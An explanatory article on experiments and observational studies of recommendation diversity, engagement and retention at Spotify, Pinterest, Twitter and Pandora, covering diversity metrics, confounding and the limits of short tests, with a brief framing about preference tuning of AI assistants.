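# Online experiments on recommendation diversity and user retention, and what they imply for AI assistants

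## How platforms measure variety, engagement and retention

A recommender system, such as those run by Spotify, YouTube and Pinterest, selects the few items each person will see from a catalogue too large to browse. These systems learn mainly from immediate behaviour (clicks, plays, saves, minutes watched), which tends to favour more of what a person already likes. Researchers and engineers have asked whether a more varied feed might lose some clicks but keep people on the service longer. If it does, a system tuned to immediate behaviour will recommend too narrow a range of items, and its operators will not see the problem in their weekly figures.

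Some researchers make a similar argument about AI assistants. Developers shape assistants with preference tuning, which trains a language model towards answers that people rate higher. *Position* (2026), which calls for assistants optimised for their users' well-being, argues that tuning on short-term preferences has favoured answers that please in the moment over answers that help later. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) collects findings that models produce less varied output after this kind of training. Both arguments resemble the one about feeds, so the quality of the evidence about feeds matters here, and it depends a great deal on what the platforms measured.

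### From catalogue to slate

A large recommender works in stages, because running the most accurate model on every item for every visit would take too much computation. *PinRec* (2025) describes how Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, uses a retrieval stage to select thousands of possibly relevant candidates and a ranking stage to pick the best. The ranking model predicts how likely the person is to act on each candidate, considered separately. A re-ranker then orders the slate (the set of items that appear together on one page or one stretch of a feed) and adds most of the deliberate variety. He, He and colleagues, engineers at Pinterest, explained in an April 2026 post that the earlier stages mostly optimise for actions on a single Pin, such as a save, while the re-ranker determines the composition of the whole feed.

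Re-rankers usually work greedily, choosing one item at a time. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) describes the re-ranker as selecting a smaller set from a shortlist by weighing relevance against diversity. For example, a shortlist might contain three cake recipes, with predicted chances of a save of 9.0%, 8.8% and 8.7%, a garden photo at 8.0% and a bookshelf at 7.5%. Sorting by prediction alone would fill a three-item slate with cake. The result changes if the re-ranker subtracts a penalty of two percentage points times the item's similarity to the closest item already in the slate, where two cakes have similarity 0.9 and any other pair 0.1. The re-ranker still picks the best cake first, but the next cake's score drops to 7.0%, so the garden photo comes second at 7.8% and the bookshelf third at 7.3%. The mixed slate has 24.5 expected saves per hundred showings, compared with 26.5 for the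 all-cake slate.

The predicted loss from adding variety is two saves per hundred. But the ranking model scored each cake separately, and a person who has just scrolled past two cakes may care less about a third. The real loss could be smaller than predicted, or zero, and finding out requires an experiment.

Production systems use more elaborate versions of the same trade-off. From 2021, Pinterest's re-ranker used a determinantal point process, a probability model over sets of items. For a pair of items, the set's score is the product of their squared quality terms and 1 − *s*², where *s* is their similarity, so near-duplicates score close to zero together however good each is alone. In early 2025 the company moved to a method that looks at a sliding window of recent positions and penalizes themes that are already overrepresented there. Neither method can add items that are missing from the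 shortlist. Fan, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* that standard retrieval models often lean towards the most common uses of the service, which leaves a re-ranker with little variety to choose from.

### A/B tests and holdouts

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two or more versions of a service and compares what they do next. The groups therefore differ at the start only by chance, and with enough users those differences become small.

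*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in seventeen countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on the service. It ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019. Every user saw a shelf of ten podcast suggestions near the top of the app's home screen. Spotify filled the control group's shelf with the podcasts most popular among people of the user's gender, age bracket and country. A neural network chose the treatment group's suggestions using each person's music listening and demographic information. Podcast streams per user were 28.90% higher in the treatment group, at about 0.099 compared with about 0.077, almost entirely because more people tried a podcast.

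Such tests often last two weeks, which makes it hard to measure retention, meaning whether users are still active after a stated period. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from fifteen online platforms and four universities. Typical tests at the platforms ran from three days to three months. The workshop's standard problem was to use a week of clicks, likes and similar signals to predict how a ranking change would affect daily active users, the number of people who use the service on a given day, six months later. Participants thought chatbots may pose a similar problem when the model changes. They reported that on social media, a ranking change takes around a month to show half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect builds up along a simple exponential curve, a two-week test would catch a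 little over a quarter of it.

A holdout measures long-run effects by keeping one group of users on the old version for months and comparing them with users on the new one. Pinterest ran a holdout for more than a year on badging, which puts a notification mark on the app's icon, and saw the gain in daily active users shrink from 7% to 2.5%. Platforms tend to reserve holdouts for the biggest changes, because a holdout denies some users what the company believes is an improvement and engineers have to maintain the old version. The new version also often keeps changing while the holdout runs, so the final comparison mixes the effects of many updates. Platforms therefore base most decisions on surrogates, short-run measures that predict a long-run outcome with varying success.

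### How varied is a slate?

Holtz and colleagues needed a number for variety, and they used Shannon entropy over podcast categories. If *s*ᶜ is the share of items in category *c*, then

H = −Σ *s*ᶜ ln *s*ᶜ

with the sum running over all the categories. Five items in one category give zero. Five items in five different categories give ln 5, about 1.61, which is the most that five items can reach. Entropy rises both when more categories appear and when the shares become more even.

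The main alternative compares items directly instead of using categories. A model assigns each item an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar lists. The measure is the average similarity of all pairs of items in the slate, and a low average means a varied slate. Spotify uses a related measure, the GS-score, to distinguish broad listeners from narrow ones.

This illustration uses two slates of five podcasts, with category names from Spotify's own list and invented similarity scores. Two podcasts score 0.9 if they are in the same category, 0.6 if they are in neighbouring categories and 0.1 if they are in unrelated ones.

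| | Slate A | Slate B |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 2 True Crime, 2 Stories, 1 Society & Culture | 2 True Crime, 2 Sports & Recreation, 1 Business & Technology |
| Category shares | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.055 | 1.055 |
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.66 | 0.26 |

Both slates have the same entropy, −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.055, whatever the categories are. Five items make ten pairs, two within a category and eight across categories. The average similarity is therefore (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.66 for Slate A and (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.26 for Slate B. Most listeners would call B more varied. Entropy doesn't capture this difference because it treats True Crime as equally far from Stories and Sports. Holtz and colleagues list the similarity of categories among the things still worth measuring.

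The accuracy of pairwise similarity depends on the quality of the embedding, and two companies with different embeddings cannot compare their figures. The standard version also ignores order, as Slokom notes in *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?* (2024), so a feed that opens with two crime podcasts back to back scores the same as one that spaces them out. *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some researchers have argued that the traditional measures match users' own sense of variety poorly. If they are right, a platform could raise its diversity score without users noticing more variety.

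### Exposure, consumption and aggregate diversity

Both formulas can be applied to any set of items, so a diversity figure means little unless the reader knows which items it covers. Exposure diversity is measured on the items a service shows someone, and consumption diversity on the items that person plays, reads or watches.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, measured the variety of recommended and clicked articles on a mobile news app, using six months of logs covering 1,583 user profiles. The measure was normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its largest possible value for the categories present, so it runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.84 for recommended articles and 0.54 for clicked ones. The largest category made up 37% of recommendations and 69% of clicks.

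People's clicks have lower entropy than the app's recommendations partly because people click on far fewer articles than the app recommends. Someone who clicks once has an entropy of zero, whatever their tastes. Park averaged the gap across users and got 0.288. When Park randomly cut each user's recommendations to the number of articles that user had clicked, the gap fell to 0.032 among users with at least five clicks and 0.010 among those with at least ten. By a different measure, the sum of squared category shares, clicks were still more concentrated than the matched recommendations, so some narrowing remained, but much less than in the raw figures. The recommendation log was also an incomplete record of what people saw. Only 11.29% of the clicks that Park could check went to an article in that day's list, and about 65% of all clicks came through headline modules.

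Aggregate diversity is how spread out consumption is across all users, and it can move in the opposite direction from each person's diversity. Suppose four listeners each play one comedy podcast and one news podcast. Each has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, and so does the pool of all eight plays. After a new recommender learns their tastes, one listener plays only comedy, another only news, another only sport and the last only true crime. Every individual entropy has fallen to zero, but the pool now covers four categories evenly and its entropy has doubled to 1.39. A company that tracked only the pooled entropy would report that variety had increased. Holtz and colleagues give the opposite example, in which four people who each consumed a different item all switch to the same two, so each person's consumption becomes more varied while the pool's becomes less varied.

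In the Spotify test by Holtz and colleagues, personalised suggestions made individual users' listening less varied but increased the differences between users. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower with personalised suggestions. Anyone who streams nothing has an entropy of zero, so a shelf that persuades more people to try podcasts can raise the average over all users even if every listener's choices narrow. Restricting the comparison to listeners avoids this problem but introduces another, because the personalised shelf attracted extra listeners who may differ from the rest. The researchers therefore estimated the effect separately for people who would have listened under either version, and found that their entropy also fell, by 0.070.

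They also reported a 5.96% rise in aggregate diversity, from 0.710 to 0.753. Their formula computes how far each listener's mix of categories lies from the average mix, squares that distance and averages over listeners. This is slightly different from measuring how widely all listening, pooled together, is spread across categories. Four people who each play all four categories equally score 0. If each then settles on a different single category, they score 0.25, though the pool has not changed. For this reason, *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) separates the breadth of each user's consumption from the differences between users. In its simulation, recommendations that drew on past consumption made users more alike and left each user's breadth roughly where it was, whereas in the Spotify experiment listeners became less alike and each one's breadth fell.

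### Engagement, retention and satisfaction

Engagement means immediate actions such as clicks, streams, saves and watch time. Its main appeal is that platforms can collect huge quantities of it within hours, but it is less clear what it reveals about the person. In Park's logs, a click records that someone opened an article but not whether they read it. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. People put more effort into rewording their queries to finish the same task, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The worse search engine would probably have scored higher on number of queries.

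Retention is closer to what a business wants, but it takes longer to measure and depends on much besides the quality of a feed. The workshop participants observed that people who are very active this week tend to be around next month partly because they have free time. This correlation therefore does not show that more activity this week would make people more likely to stay.

Engagement and retention can also diverge in randomized experiments. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports an online test of a conversational system whose new version raised the share of users still active after seven days by 2.60 percentage points. Total active minutes per user did not change, and sessions became 19% shorter. A platform that judged the new version by session length would have rejected it. The test was not designed to vary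 diversity, so it bears only on the choice of metric.

Satisfaction is what people report in surveys. This measure comes closest to their own view of the service, but a survey inside an app misses people who have stopped using it. Satisfaction also doesn't always match how often people use a service. Someone may open it every day out of habit, or because their playlists are there, and rate it poorly, while someone else may be content with one visit a month.

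Ratings that users volunteer raise the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared thumbs-up ratings with retention on Meta's assistant, Meta AI, counting users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first day. A thumbs-up share ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 5% higher odds of retention. Odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning, so 5% higher odds would mean that about 41% of users return instead of 40%. Even that small difference may arise because some people both like the assistant and tend to press the button, in which case training the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings would not improve retention.

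## The Spotify study of broad and narrow listeners

Spotify subscribers who play a wide range of music are much less likely to leave the service within a year than subscribers who play a narrow range. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) found this in the records of tens of millions of people, in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*. Among people who listened about equally often, the gap reached 25 percentage points. This doesn't show that more varied recommendations would keep subscribers, because the researchers measured the diversity of what people played, which depends heavily on their own choices, and did not randomise it. They did run a randomised test, but it addressed a different question.

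The study's main dataset covers the first 28 days of July 2019, which include each day of the week four times. In that period, more than 100 million users played songs around 70 billion times, or roughly 25 songs per person per day. The dataset includes only paying subscribers, because people on the free version hear advertisements, can skip only a limited number of songs an hour and cannot always pick the song they want, so their listening partly reflects the limits of the product. To follow people over time, the researchers added the first 28 days of each month from July 2018 to June 2019.

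### From playlists to similar songs

To tell how broadly someone listens, Spotify needs a way to measure how similar any two of the 50 million songs in its catalogue are. It does this with word2vec, a method that language researchers developed to give words similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, when they occur in similar contexts. Spotify treats each playlist as a document and each song as a word, and trains the model to predict a song from those around it in the playlist. Songs that often share playlists end up with similar embeddings.

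The training data came from more than 850 million playlists, mostly made by users. Spotify dropped playlists that were very short, too long to have a theme, or long out of date. Each song became a vector of 40 numbers. The similarity of two songs is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For instance, "Yesterday" by the Beatles should be close to John Lennon's "Imagine".

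The method bases similarity on which songs people put in the same playlists, not on how the music sounds. If enough people mix heavy metal and techno in their gym playlists, the two will count as fairly similar, and someone who plays both will look narrower than a musicologist might expect.

### The GS-score

The GS-score (generalist-specialist score) measures how tightly a person's songs cluster. *Generalists and Specialists* (Waller and Anderson, 2019) introduced it to study the discussion site Reddit and the programming site GitHub. In an online quiz run by Waller and Anderson, people's judgments of who was a generalist agreed closely with the score.

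Suppose a user plays song *j* a total of *w*ⱼ times, and *s*ⱼ is the song's vector. The user's centre is the average vector, weighted by plays:

μ = Σ *w*ⱼ *s*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

The score is the average similarity between the songs and that centre, again weighted by plays:

GS = Σ *w*ⱼ cos(*s*ⱼ, μ) / Σ *w*ⱼ

A high score means narrow listening, and a low score means broad listening.

These two examples use only two numbers per song. One listener splits plays evenly between a funk song at (1, 0) and a Gregorian chant at (0, 1). The centre is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. Each song has a cosine of 0.5 / 0.71 = 0.71 with the centre, so the GS-score is 0.71. Another listener plays the song at (1, 0) three times and a similar song at (0.8, 0.6) once. The centre is (0.95, 0.15). The songs' cosines with the centre are 0.988 and 0.884, so the score is (3 × 0.988 + 0.884) / 4 = 0.96.

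Scores can go much lower with 40 dimensions. A listener who played four songs equally often would score 0.5 if the songs' vectors were all at right angles to one another. The scores of Spotify's more active listeners centre around 0.5.

If all the song vectors have length 1, the GS-score is related to the average pairwise similarity used earlier for slates, because its square is the average similarity over all pairs of plays, including each play paired with itself. Of the two podcast slates with identical entropy, the crime-heavy Slate A would therefore score 0.85 and the more varied Slate B would score 0.64.

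Because the score counts each play's similarity to itself, people who play very little look like specialists whatever their taste. For example, two people might have equally broad taste, so that any two different songs they play have a similarity of 0.2 on average. If one plays two songs in the month and the other plays twenty, the first scores 0.77 and the second 0.49. Anderson and colleagues found a slight correlation of this kind, with the least active listeners the most likely to score as specialists.

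In a talk about the paper, Anderson and colleagues said they did not use entropy because it does not account for how similar items are to each other. But the GS-score had a correlation of −0.77 with entropy over genres, and the researchers expected similar results with either measure.

### Who stayed and who paid

To study retention, the researchers computed July 2018 GS-scores for tens of millions of paying subscribers who were active that month, then checked whether each person was active a year later. They grouped users by number of songs played to compare people who listened a similar amount. They used the same method with tens of millions of free users to study conversion to paid subscriptions. Spotify did not publish its average churn or conversion rate, so the figures are given in percentage points above or below those averages.

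| Outcome after one year | Specialists | Generalists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn, least active subscribers | 30 above average | 5 above average | 25 |
| Churn, highly active subscribers | 3 above average | 7 below average | 10 |
| Conversion to paid, most active free users | 3 above average | 38 above average | 35 |

The researchers illustrate the size of these differences by supposing that 20% of all subscribers leave in a year. Half of the least active specialists would then leave, compared with a quarter of the least active generalists. Among highly active subscribers, the rates would be 23% for specialists and 13% for generalists. In the more active groups, the GS-score was a better predictor of who would stay than further differences in the number of songs played. The researchers found this remarkable because activity is traditionally the strongest predictor of retention.

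Part of the 25-point gap among the least active subscribers may reflect how much they listened rather than how broadly. That group includes people who played two songs in the month and people who played many more. Those who played two songs will tend to have high GS-scores, for the arithmetical reason above, and are probably also the most likely to leave the service. This problem shrinks as the number of plays grows, so the 10-point gap among highly active subscribers is better evidence.

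Generalists could convert to paid subscriptions more often because the paid product suits them better, even if hearing varied music didn't make them like Spotify more. Paying removes the limits on skipping and choosing songs, and those limits probably frustrate someone who wants to move between many kinds of music more than someone who is happy with one kind.

The basic pattern also appears on Reddit and GitHub. Waller and Anderson analysed about 900 million comments that 11.4 million people wrote on Reddit in 2017, along with 413 million actions on GitHub. Generalists were much more likely than specialists to remain on the platform as a whole, especially on Reddit, but specialists were more likely to become long-term members of any particular community they joined.

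### Music that users chose and music that algorithms chose

Anderson and colleagues also asked whether recommendations narrow people's listening. They counted a play as user-chosen if the person searched for the song, played it from their own collection or used a playlist that another user had made. They counted it as algorithm-chosen if it came from a personalised playlist, a radio station built around a starting song, or one of Spotify's curated playlists. They then computed separate GS-scores for each person's user-chosen and algorithm-chosen songs. For the vast majority of people, the user-chosen songs were more varied.

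Some of this narrowness is close to automatic, since recommenders look for songs similar to what a person has already played. The researchers suggest two explanations for the rest. People may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search when they want something new, in which case the algorithms aren't changing anyone's taste. Or the algorithms may push people towards narrower listening. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The randomised podcast test by Holtz and colleagues supports the second, because personalised suggestions made individual listening narrower, but it involved podcasts rather than music.

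Calling all of this listening algorithm-chosen may also hide differences. *Follow the guides* (2021), which compared music streaming with French radio, separated algorithmic recommendations from editorial ones and sorted users into four types. The two kinds could push the variety of people's listening in opposite directions, and the effect depended strongly on the type of user. The researcher Roth explained in CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, that listeners have different attitudes towards recommendations and that any filtering effect varies accordingly. An average across all Spotify users could therefore combine people whose listening narrows with people whose listening broadens.

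The answer also depends on what people would do without the service. Coavoux and Aussant (2025) used a 2018 French survey to match people who used streaming platforms with similar people who did not. They estimated that using the platforms increased the variety of music, films and television that people consumed, with the largest effect for television. A subscriber can hear more varied music than they would without Spotify, even if the songs its algorithms choose are less varied than the ones they pick themselves.

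### How stable breadth is, and how it changes

To compare people over time, Anderson and colleagues ranked each subscriber's GS-score against those of others with similar activity in the same month. The correlation between a person's rank in July 2018 and their rank a month later was 0.72, and after a year it was 0.56. The researchers concluded that breadth is an inherent trait of how a person uses Spotify.

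The correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart probably overstates how much people changed. A month is a short sample, and the researchers took the correlation of 0.72 between the first two months as a sign that a single month's score is noisy. If people's underlying breadth did not change between those two months, noise alone would account for the 0.72, and the correlation between underlying breadth at the start and a year later would be about 0.56 / 0.72, or 0.78. This calculation covers only people who played at least one song in both months being compared, so it leaves out most of those who quit.

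The researchers compared where plays came from for subscribers whose listening had broadened between July 2018 and July 2019 and for those whose listening had narrowed. People who had broadened played relatively more from their own playlists and collections and less from radio, charts and editorial playlists. The researchers describe this as people becoming more varied by moving away from algorithmic listening.

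The comparison doesn't fully support that description. It covers only the two groups' plays in July 2019, so some of the difference could have existed a year earlier. Algorithm-chosen songs are also usually the narrower part of a person's listening, so anyone who plays fewer of them for any reason, such as starting to make playlists, will tend to get a broader score.

### The one-week test of three rankers

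The randomised part of the paper asked whether generalists and specialists respond differently to recommendations. Spotify used seven playlists, "All Out 50s" to "All Out 10s", each devoted to a decade. Each had a pool of more than 400 songs, from which an algorithm selected 70 to 100 for a given user. People on the free version then heard songs picked at random from the top of their list. For one week, Spotify randomly divided 540,000 free users who played these playlists among three rankers:

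- The popularity ranker put the most popular songs first, without personalisation.
- The relevance ranker put first the songs whose vectors were most similar to the user's centre.
- The learned ranker used a neural network, trained on six million pairs of users and songs to predict whether the person would play the song to the end.

The researchers counted songs played as a sign of satisfaction and songs skipped as a sign of dissatisfaction.

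| Change of ranker | User type | Songs played | Songs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance instead of popularity | Specialists | +25.66% | +2.89% |
| Relevance instead of popularity | Generalists | +10.03% | +4.71% |
| Learned instead of relevance | Specialists | +1.30% | −9.76% |
| Learned instead of relevance | Generalists | +1.82% | +0.90% |

Ranking by relevance increased plays for both groups, and the gain was more than twice as large for specialists as for generalists. Multiplying the effects of the two steps gives the total effect of moving from popularity to the learned ranker. Specialists played about 27% more songs and skipped 7% fewer, while generalists played about 12% more and skipped 6% more.

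The definition of relevance helps explain why generalists gained less. The centre for the listener of funk and Gregorian chant is halfway between the two. The relevance ranker would give its highest score to a song at that midpoint, although the listener has never played anything like it, and would score both funk and chant lower. For the listener with a GS-score of 0.96, the centre is next to the songs they play. A single average vector may therefore describe generalists badly, and a ranker that stored several centres per person might do better. The researchers similarly called for recommendation methods that take a user's breadth into account.

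This test randomised the ranker rather than variety, and the paper does not report how similar the songs in each version were to one another. All the songs in a playlist also came from one decade, which limited how varied any version could be. The test did not measure retention, and a week would have been too short to learn much about it. Random assignment shows that the relevance ranker caused more plays within each group, but it can't show that broad listening causes loyalty, because nobody assigned users to be generalists or specialists.

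Specialists are the most likely to leave, and their plays would also drop the most if Spotify ranked by popularity instead of relevance. If varied recommendations, like popularity-ranked ones, are less tailored to the person, adding variety would reduce immediate engagement most among the users it was meant to keep.

### Explanations for the gap in churn

Anderson and colleagues wrote on a slide for their talk that "our analyses are correlational", and they did not claim that varied listening causes people to stay. In the paper, they mention that the link could reflect a causal effect, greater engagement among people who listen broadly, or more fundamental differences between users.

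Their example of the second possibility is the engaged music lover, who both explores widely and keeps a subscription. Suppose that, among people who play the same number of songs, music lovers have a 10% chance of leaving within a year and casual listeners have a 30% chance. If 80% of generalists and 30% of specialists are music lovers, then 14% of generalists and 24% of specialists would leave. This reproduces the 10-point gap among highly active subscribers even though variety has no effect. Grouping people by number of plays doesn't solve the problem, because a casual listener who leaves music on all day can play as many songs as a music lover.

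In the paper's data, subscribers over 45 had narrower user-chosen listening and broader algorithm-chosen listening than those aged 18 to 24, and some combinations of the two scores were about seven times as likely in one age group as in the other. The churn analysis grouped people by activity but not by age. Shared accounts could matter too. A family that shares a login will look like one person with very broad taste, and it may be slower to cancel because several people would have to agree.

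People's own playlists could also explain the link between breadth and retention. People whose listening broadened relied more on playlists they had made themselves. Years of saved playlists give someone a reason to stay with Spotify, even if every playlist is in the same genre. In that case, helping people build collections might improve retention, while recommending unfamiliar songs might not.

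The GS-score may be stable because breadth is mostly a fixed trait, in which case a more varied feed may do little to turn specialists into generalists. But it could also be stable because Spotify keeps recommending the same kind of music to the same people. The researchers suggest that a varied first experience on the service might have lasting effects, but they left testing this to future work.

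The paper brings together two claims, that recommendations make listening narrower and that narrower listening makes people leave. Even if both are true, recommendations don't necessarily drive people away on balance, since good ones could also keep people on the service by saving them effort. The researchers raise only the possibility that recommendations are "partially counterproductive" in the long term. They call for experiments on the causal question but warn that a simple one might test the wrong thing, because varied listening can mean anything from a well-curated mix to songs picked at random.

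### Later studies of variety and retention

Later observational studies have tried to make fairer comparisons, mostly by following people whose use of a service was changing.

*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) is a Google study of a recommendation platform with billions of users. The researchers followed two million infrequent visitors for 20 weeks, and about 2.3% became frequent visitors. In a longer follow-up, this change took a median of 14 weeks. When the researchers compared people who became frequent visitors with those who did not, the variety of what people consumed was one of several behaviours associated with more frequent visits. Because everyone started as an infrequent visitor, long-standing heavy use cannot explain the association. But people who begin to visit more often for some other reason will come across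 more topics, so the extra variety could be a result of the extra visits.

The team measured variety in three ways, partly to deal with this problem. One measure was entropy over 10,000 topic clusters. Entropy rises with the number of topics, so they added a version that subtracts the logarithm of that number. An even split then scores 0 whether it covers two topics or five. This version measures only how evenly people divide their attention, so it removes the effect of having seen more topics but also most of what people ordinarily mean by broader interests.

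Toriumi and Yamamoto (2024), in *Informational Health*, instead used matching to compare news readers who viewed varied articles with those who viewed similar ones, using data from the Japanese company Gunosy. They estimated how likely each person was to read varied articles given their recorded characteristics (a propensity score), then compared readers with similar scores. Those who read varied articles were more likely to continue using the service, with an estimated effect of 0.28 in 2019 and 0.17 in 2021.

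These estimates are hard to interpret. The paper calls the varied readers an "intervention group", although they chose their own articles. It also doesn't state the units of the effect or list the characteristics that the researchers matched on. If the numbers are differences in the share of people who stayed, they are as large as Spotify's biggest gaps. The 2019 estimate is 70 times its standard error, which rules out chance, but an unrecorded difference, such as general curiosity, could have led some people both to read widely and to stay.

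The most informative of the later studies is Wang, Ryzner and colleagues' *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which looked at Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers wanted to know which behaviour on a given day predicted this. They combined 174 measures of behaviour into about a thousand and used them to train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Given one person who became active and one who did not, the model ranked the right one higher about 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

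The researchers measured each behaviour in two ways. The first compared it with the person's own history, without adjusting for how many Pins the person saw that day. The second divided it by the number of Pins seen and subtracted the person's usual rate. For example, someone who normally sees 100 Pins and interacts with 5 categories might one day see 400 Pins and interact with 12. The number of categories has more than doubled, but the rate has dropped from 5 per hundred Pins to 3.

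This adjustment reversed some of the results. Light interaction with many categories was strongly associated with more later activity before the adjustment, and just as strongly associated with less after it. Deep engagement across varied content was still associated with more later activity, although the association weakened from high to medium, and it ranked among the most important predictors in the model. Wang and colleagues interpret the shallow measures as mainly identifying people who had scrolled through a lot of Pins.

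The Spotify study makes no equivalent adjustment. Its activity groups hold the number of plays roughly constant, which removes some of the same confusion, but the GS-score counts every play equally. A subscriber who comes to love five genres can therefore get the same score as one who samples five genres while looking for something to like. On Pinterest, the corresponding kinds of variety predicted opposite outcomes.

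## How correlations and short tests can mislead about retention

A company can take two shortcuts to predict whether a change will keep people on its service next year. It can look at which habits correlate with staying among its current users, as Spotify did with broad listening, or it can run a randomised test for a couple of weeks and assume the early result will last. Correlations among users were badly misleading in two large experiments where they could be checked. Short tests have been more reliable, usually getting the direction of an effect right even when they get its size wrong.

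### Confounding

Confounding occurs when something else influences both a behaviour and an outcome, so that the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. For example, a keen interest in music can lead someone both to listen widely and to keep her subscription. An analyst who assumed that listening widely caused the invented gap in churn between generalists and specialists would expect specialists' churn to drop from 24% to 14% if Spotify got them to listen as widely as generalists. But in this example it would stay at 24%, because the same share of them would still be casual listeners.

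Analysts can deal with a confounder by comparing only people who are alike on it, such as music lovers with other music lovers, but they have to measure it first. The number of songs played is a poor measure of love of music. Random assignment avoids the problem even when no one can identify the music lovers.

### Varied contacts on Twitter

Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, examined both the correlation between structural diversity and retention and the causal effect on the same service, Twitter (now X). Structural diversity means how varied a person's contacts are. Someone who follows a mix of colleagues, relatives and school friends has a more diverse network than someone who follows twenty colleagues who all know one another. Earlier studies had found that people with diverse networks were more likely to adopt online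 services and keep using them. This could be because a service is more useful if it connects several parts of a person's life, or because something else, such as being young, makes people both more likely to have diverse networks and more likely to stay.

The researchers measured the diversity of a new user's network by the average similarity between pairs of accounts the user followed, treating two accounts as similar if many of the same people followed both. They counted a user as retained if the person visited Twitter at least once between 90 and 120 days after joining. Among new users outside the experiment, those who started with more diverse networks were more likely to be retained, as earlier research would predict.

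The experiment drew on a sample of 4.2 million people who joined in 2016. During sign-up, Twitter showed each person a list of accounts to follow, mostly their phone and email contacts and friends of those contacts. The researchers grouped the candidates for this list into clusters of similar accounts and randomly assigned people to one of four versions:

- The low-diversity group saw 20 accounts from the largest cluster at the top of the list.
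- The medium-diversity group saw ten from each of the two largest clusters.
- The high-diversity group saw seven from each of the two largest clusters and six from the third.
- The control group saw Twitter's usual list.

Only about 500,000 people, or 12% of the sample, had enough candidates in separate clusters for all of these lists to be possible. About 2% of them followed exactly the top 20 accounts, which a "follow all" button made easier. The researchers based their main comparison on this 2%, because people who picked their own mix of accounts ended up with similar networks whichever list they saw. Among the "follow all" users, average similarity was 0.084 in the low-diversity group and 0.051 in the high-diversity group.

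The correlation did not appear when users were assigned to groups at random. Retention was about the same in all three groups with altered lists. Measured relative to the average for "follow all" users, the difference between the least and most diverse groups had a 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.07, with a midpoint of 0.015. If half of the "follow all" users were still active after three months, that interval would run from −2 to +3.5 percentage points. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much they tweeted or how many tweets they liked in their first 30 days.

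The interval is fairly wide because the comparison rests on roughly 2,500 people per group. The test could easily have missed an effect of 2% or 3% of average retention, which would matter a great deal to Twitter. "Follow all" users are also an unusual group, and they pressed the button after seeing their list, so different lists could have led different kinds of people to press it. The researchers found little sign of this. Between 1.8% and 2.1% of eligible users in each group followed all the suggestions, and those who did had a nearly identical mix of countries, languages, email providers and devices across groups.

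Another comparison supports the researchers' conclusion without relying on the small group. Among eligible users who saw Twitter's usual list, diversity and retention were much less correlated than among new users in general. Much of the original correlation therefore came from comparing people who could have formed either kind of network with people who couldn't.

The experiment changed whose posts people saw, which does not necessarily change how varied the posts are, since three circles of friends might all post about football. It still bears on the suggestion by Anderson and colleagues that a varied first experience could have lasting effects. Twitter gave some newcomers a more varied start, and the difference in their networks persisted, but their retention did not measurably improve.

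### Why statistical controls may not help

Researchers without an experiment usually try to reduce confounding with statistical controls. An experiment at Pandora, an American music streaming service, provides an unusually good check on how well this works. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experiment ran from June 2014 to April 2016 and covered almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned people to different numbers of advertisements and kept them in the same group for 21 months. The heaviest group heard 84% more advertisements per hour than the lightest, about 5.0 versus 2.7.

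The researchers then ignored the random assignment and tried to estimate the same effects from the 18 million listeners in the control group. Even these listeners heard different numbers of advertisements, partly because advertisers wanted to reach some ages and cities more than others.

| Method | Effect of one more ad per hour on listening hours | Effect on days active |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
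| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| The same, controlling for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Using only differences in advertiser demand by age and city | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Following the same listeners over 20 months | −6.6% | −2.4% |

The simple comparison overstated the effect on hours by about two thirds. Adding controls made the estimate three times too large, and the method based on advertiser demand made it more than five times too large. Someone with no experiment to compare against would have seen the more careful methods point to a bigger effect and might reasonably have concluded that the simple comparison was too low. Following the same people over time came close for days active, though it was still almost three times too high for hours. (The experiment gives −2.3% and −2.1% for the people whom that last method covers.)

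Goli and colleagues suspect that much of the error arose because advertising affected listening and listening also affected advertising. Advertisers limit how often one person hears the same advertisement, so someone who listens all day runs out of new ones and hears fewer per hour. Heavy listening would therefore be correlated with fewer advertisements per hour even if advertisements discouraged nobody from listening.

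Observational methods also got the direction wrong for paid subscriptions. In the experiment, more advertisements led more people to pay for the version without them, while the observational methods suggested that fewer would.

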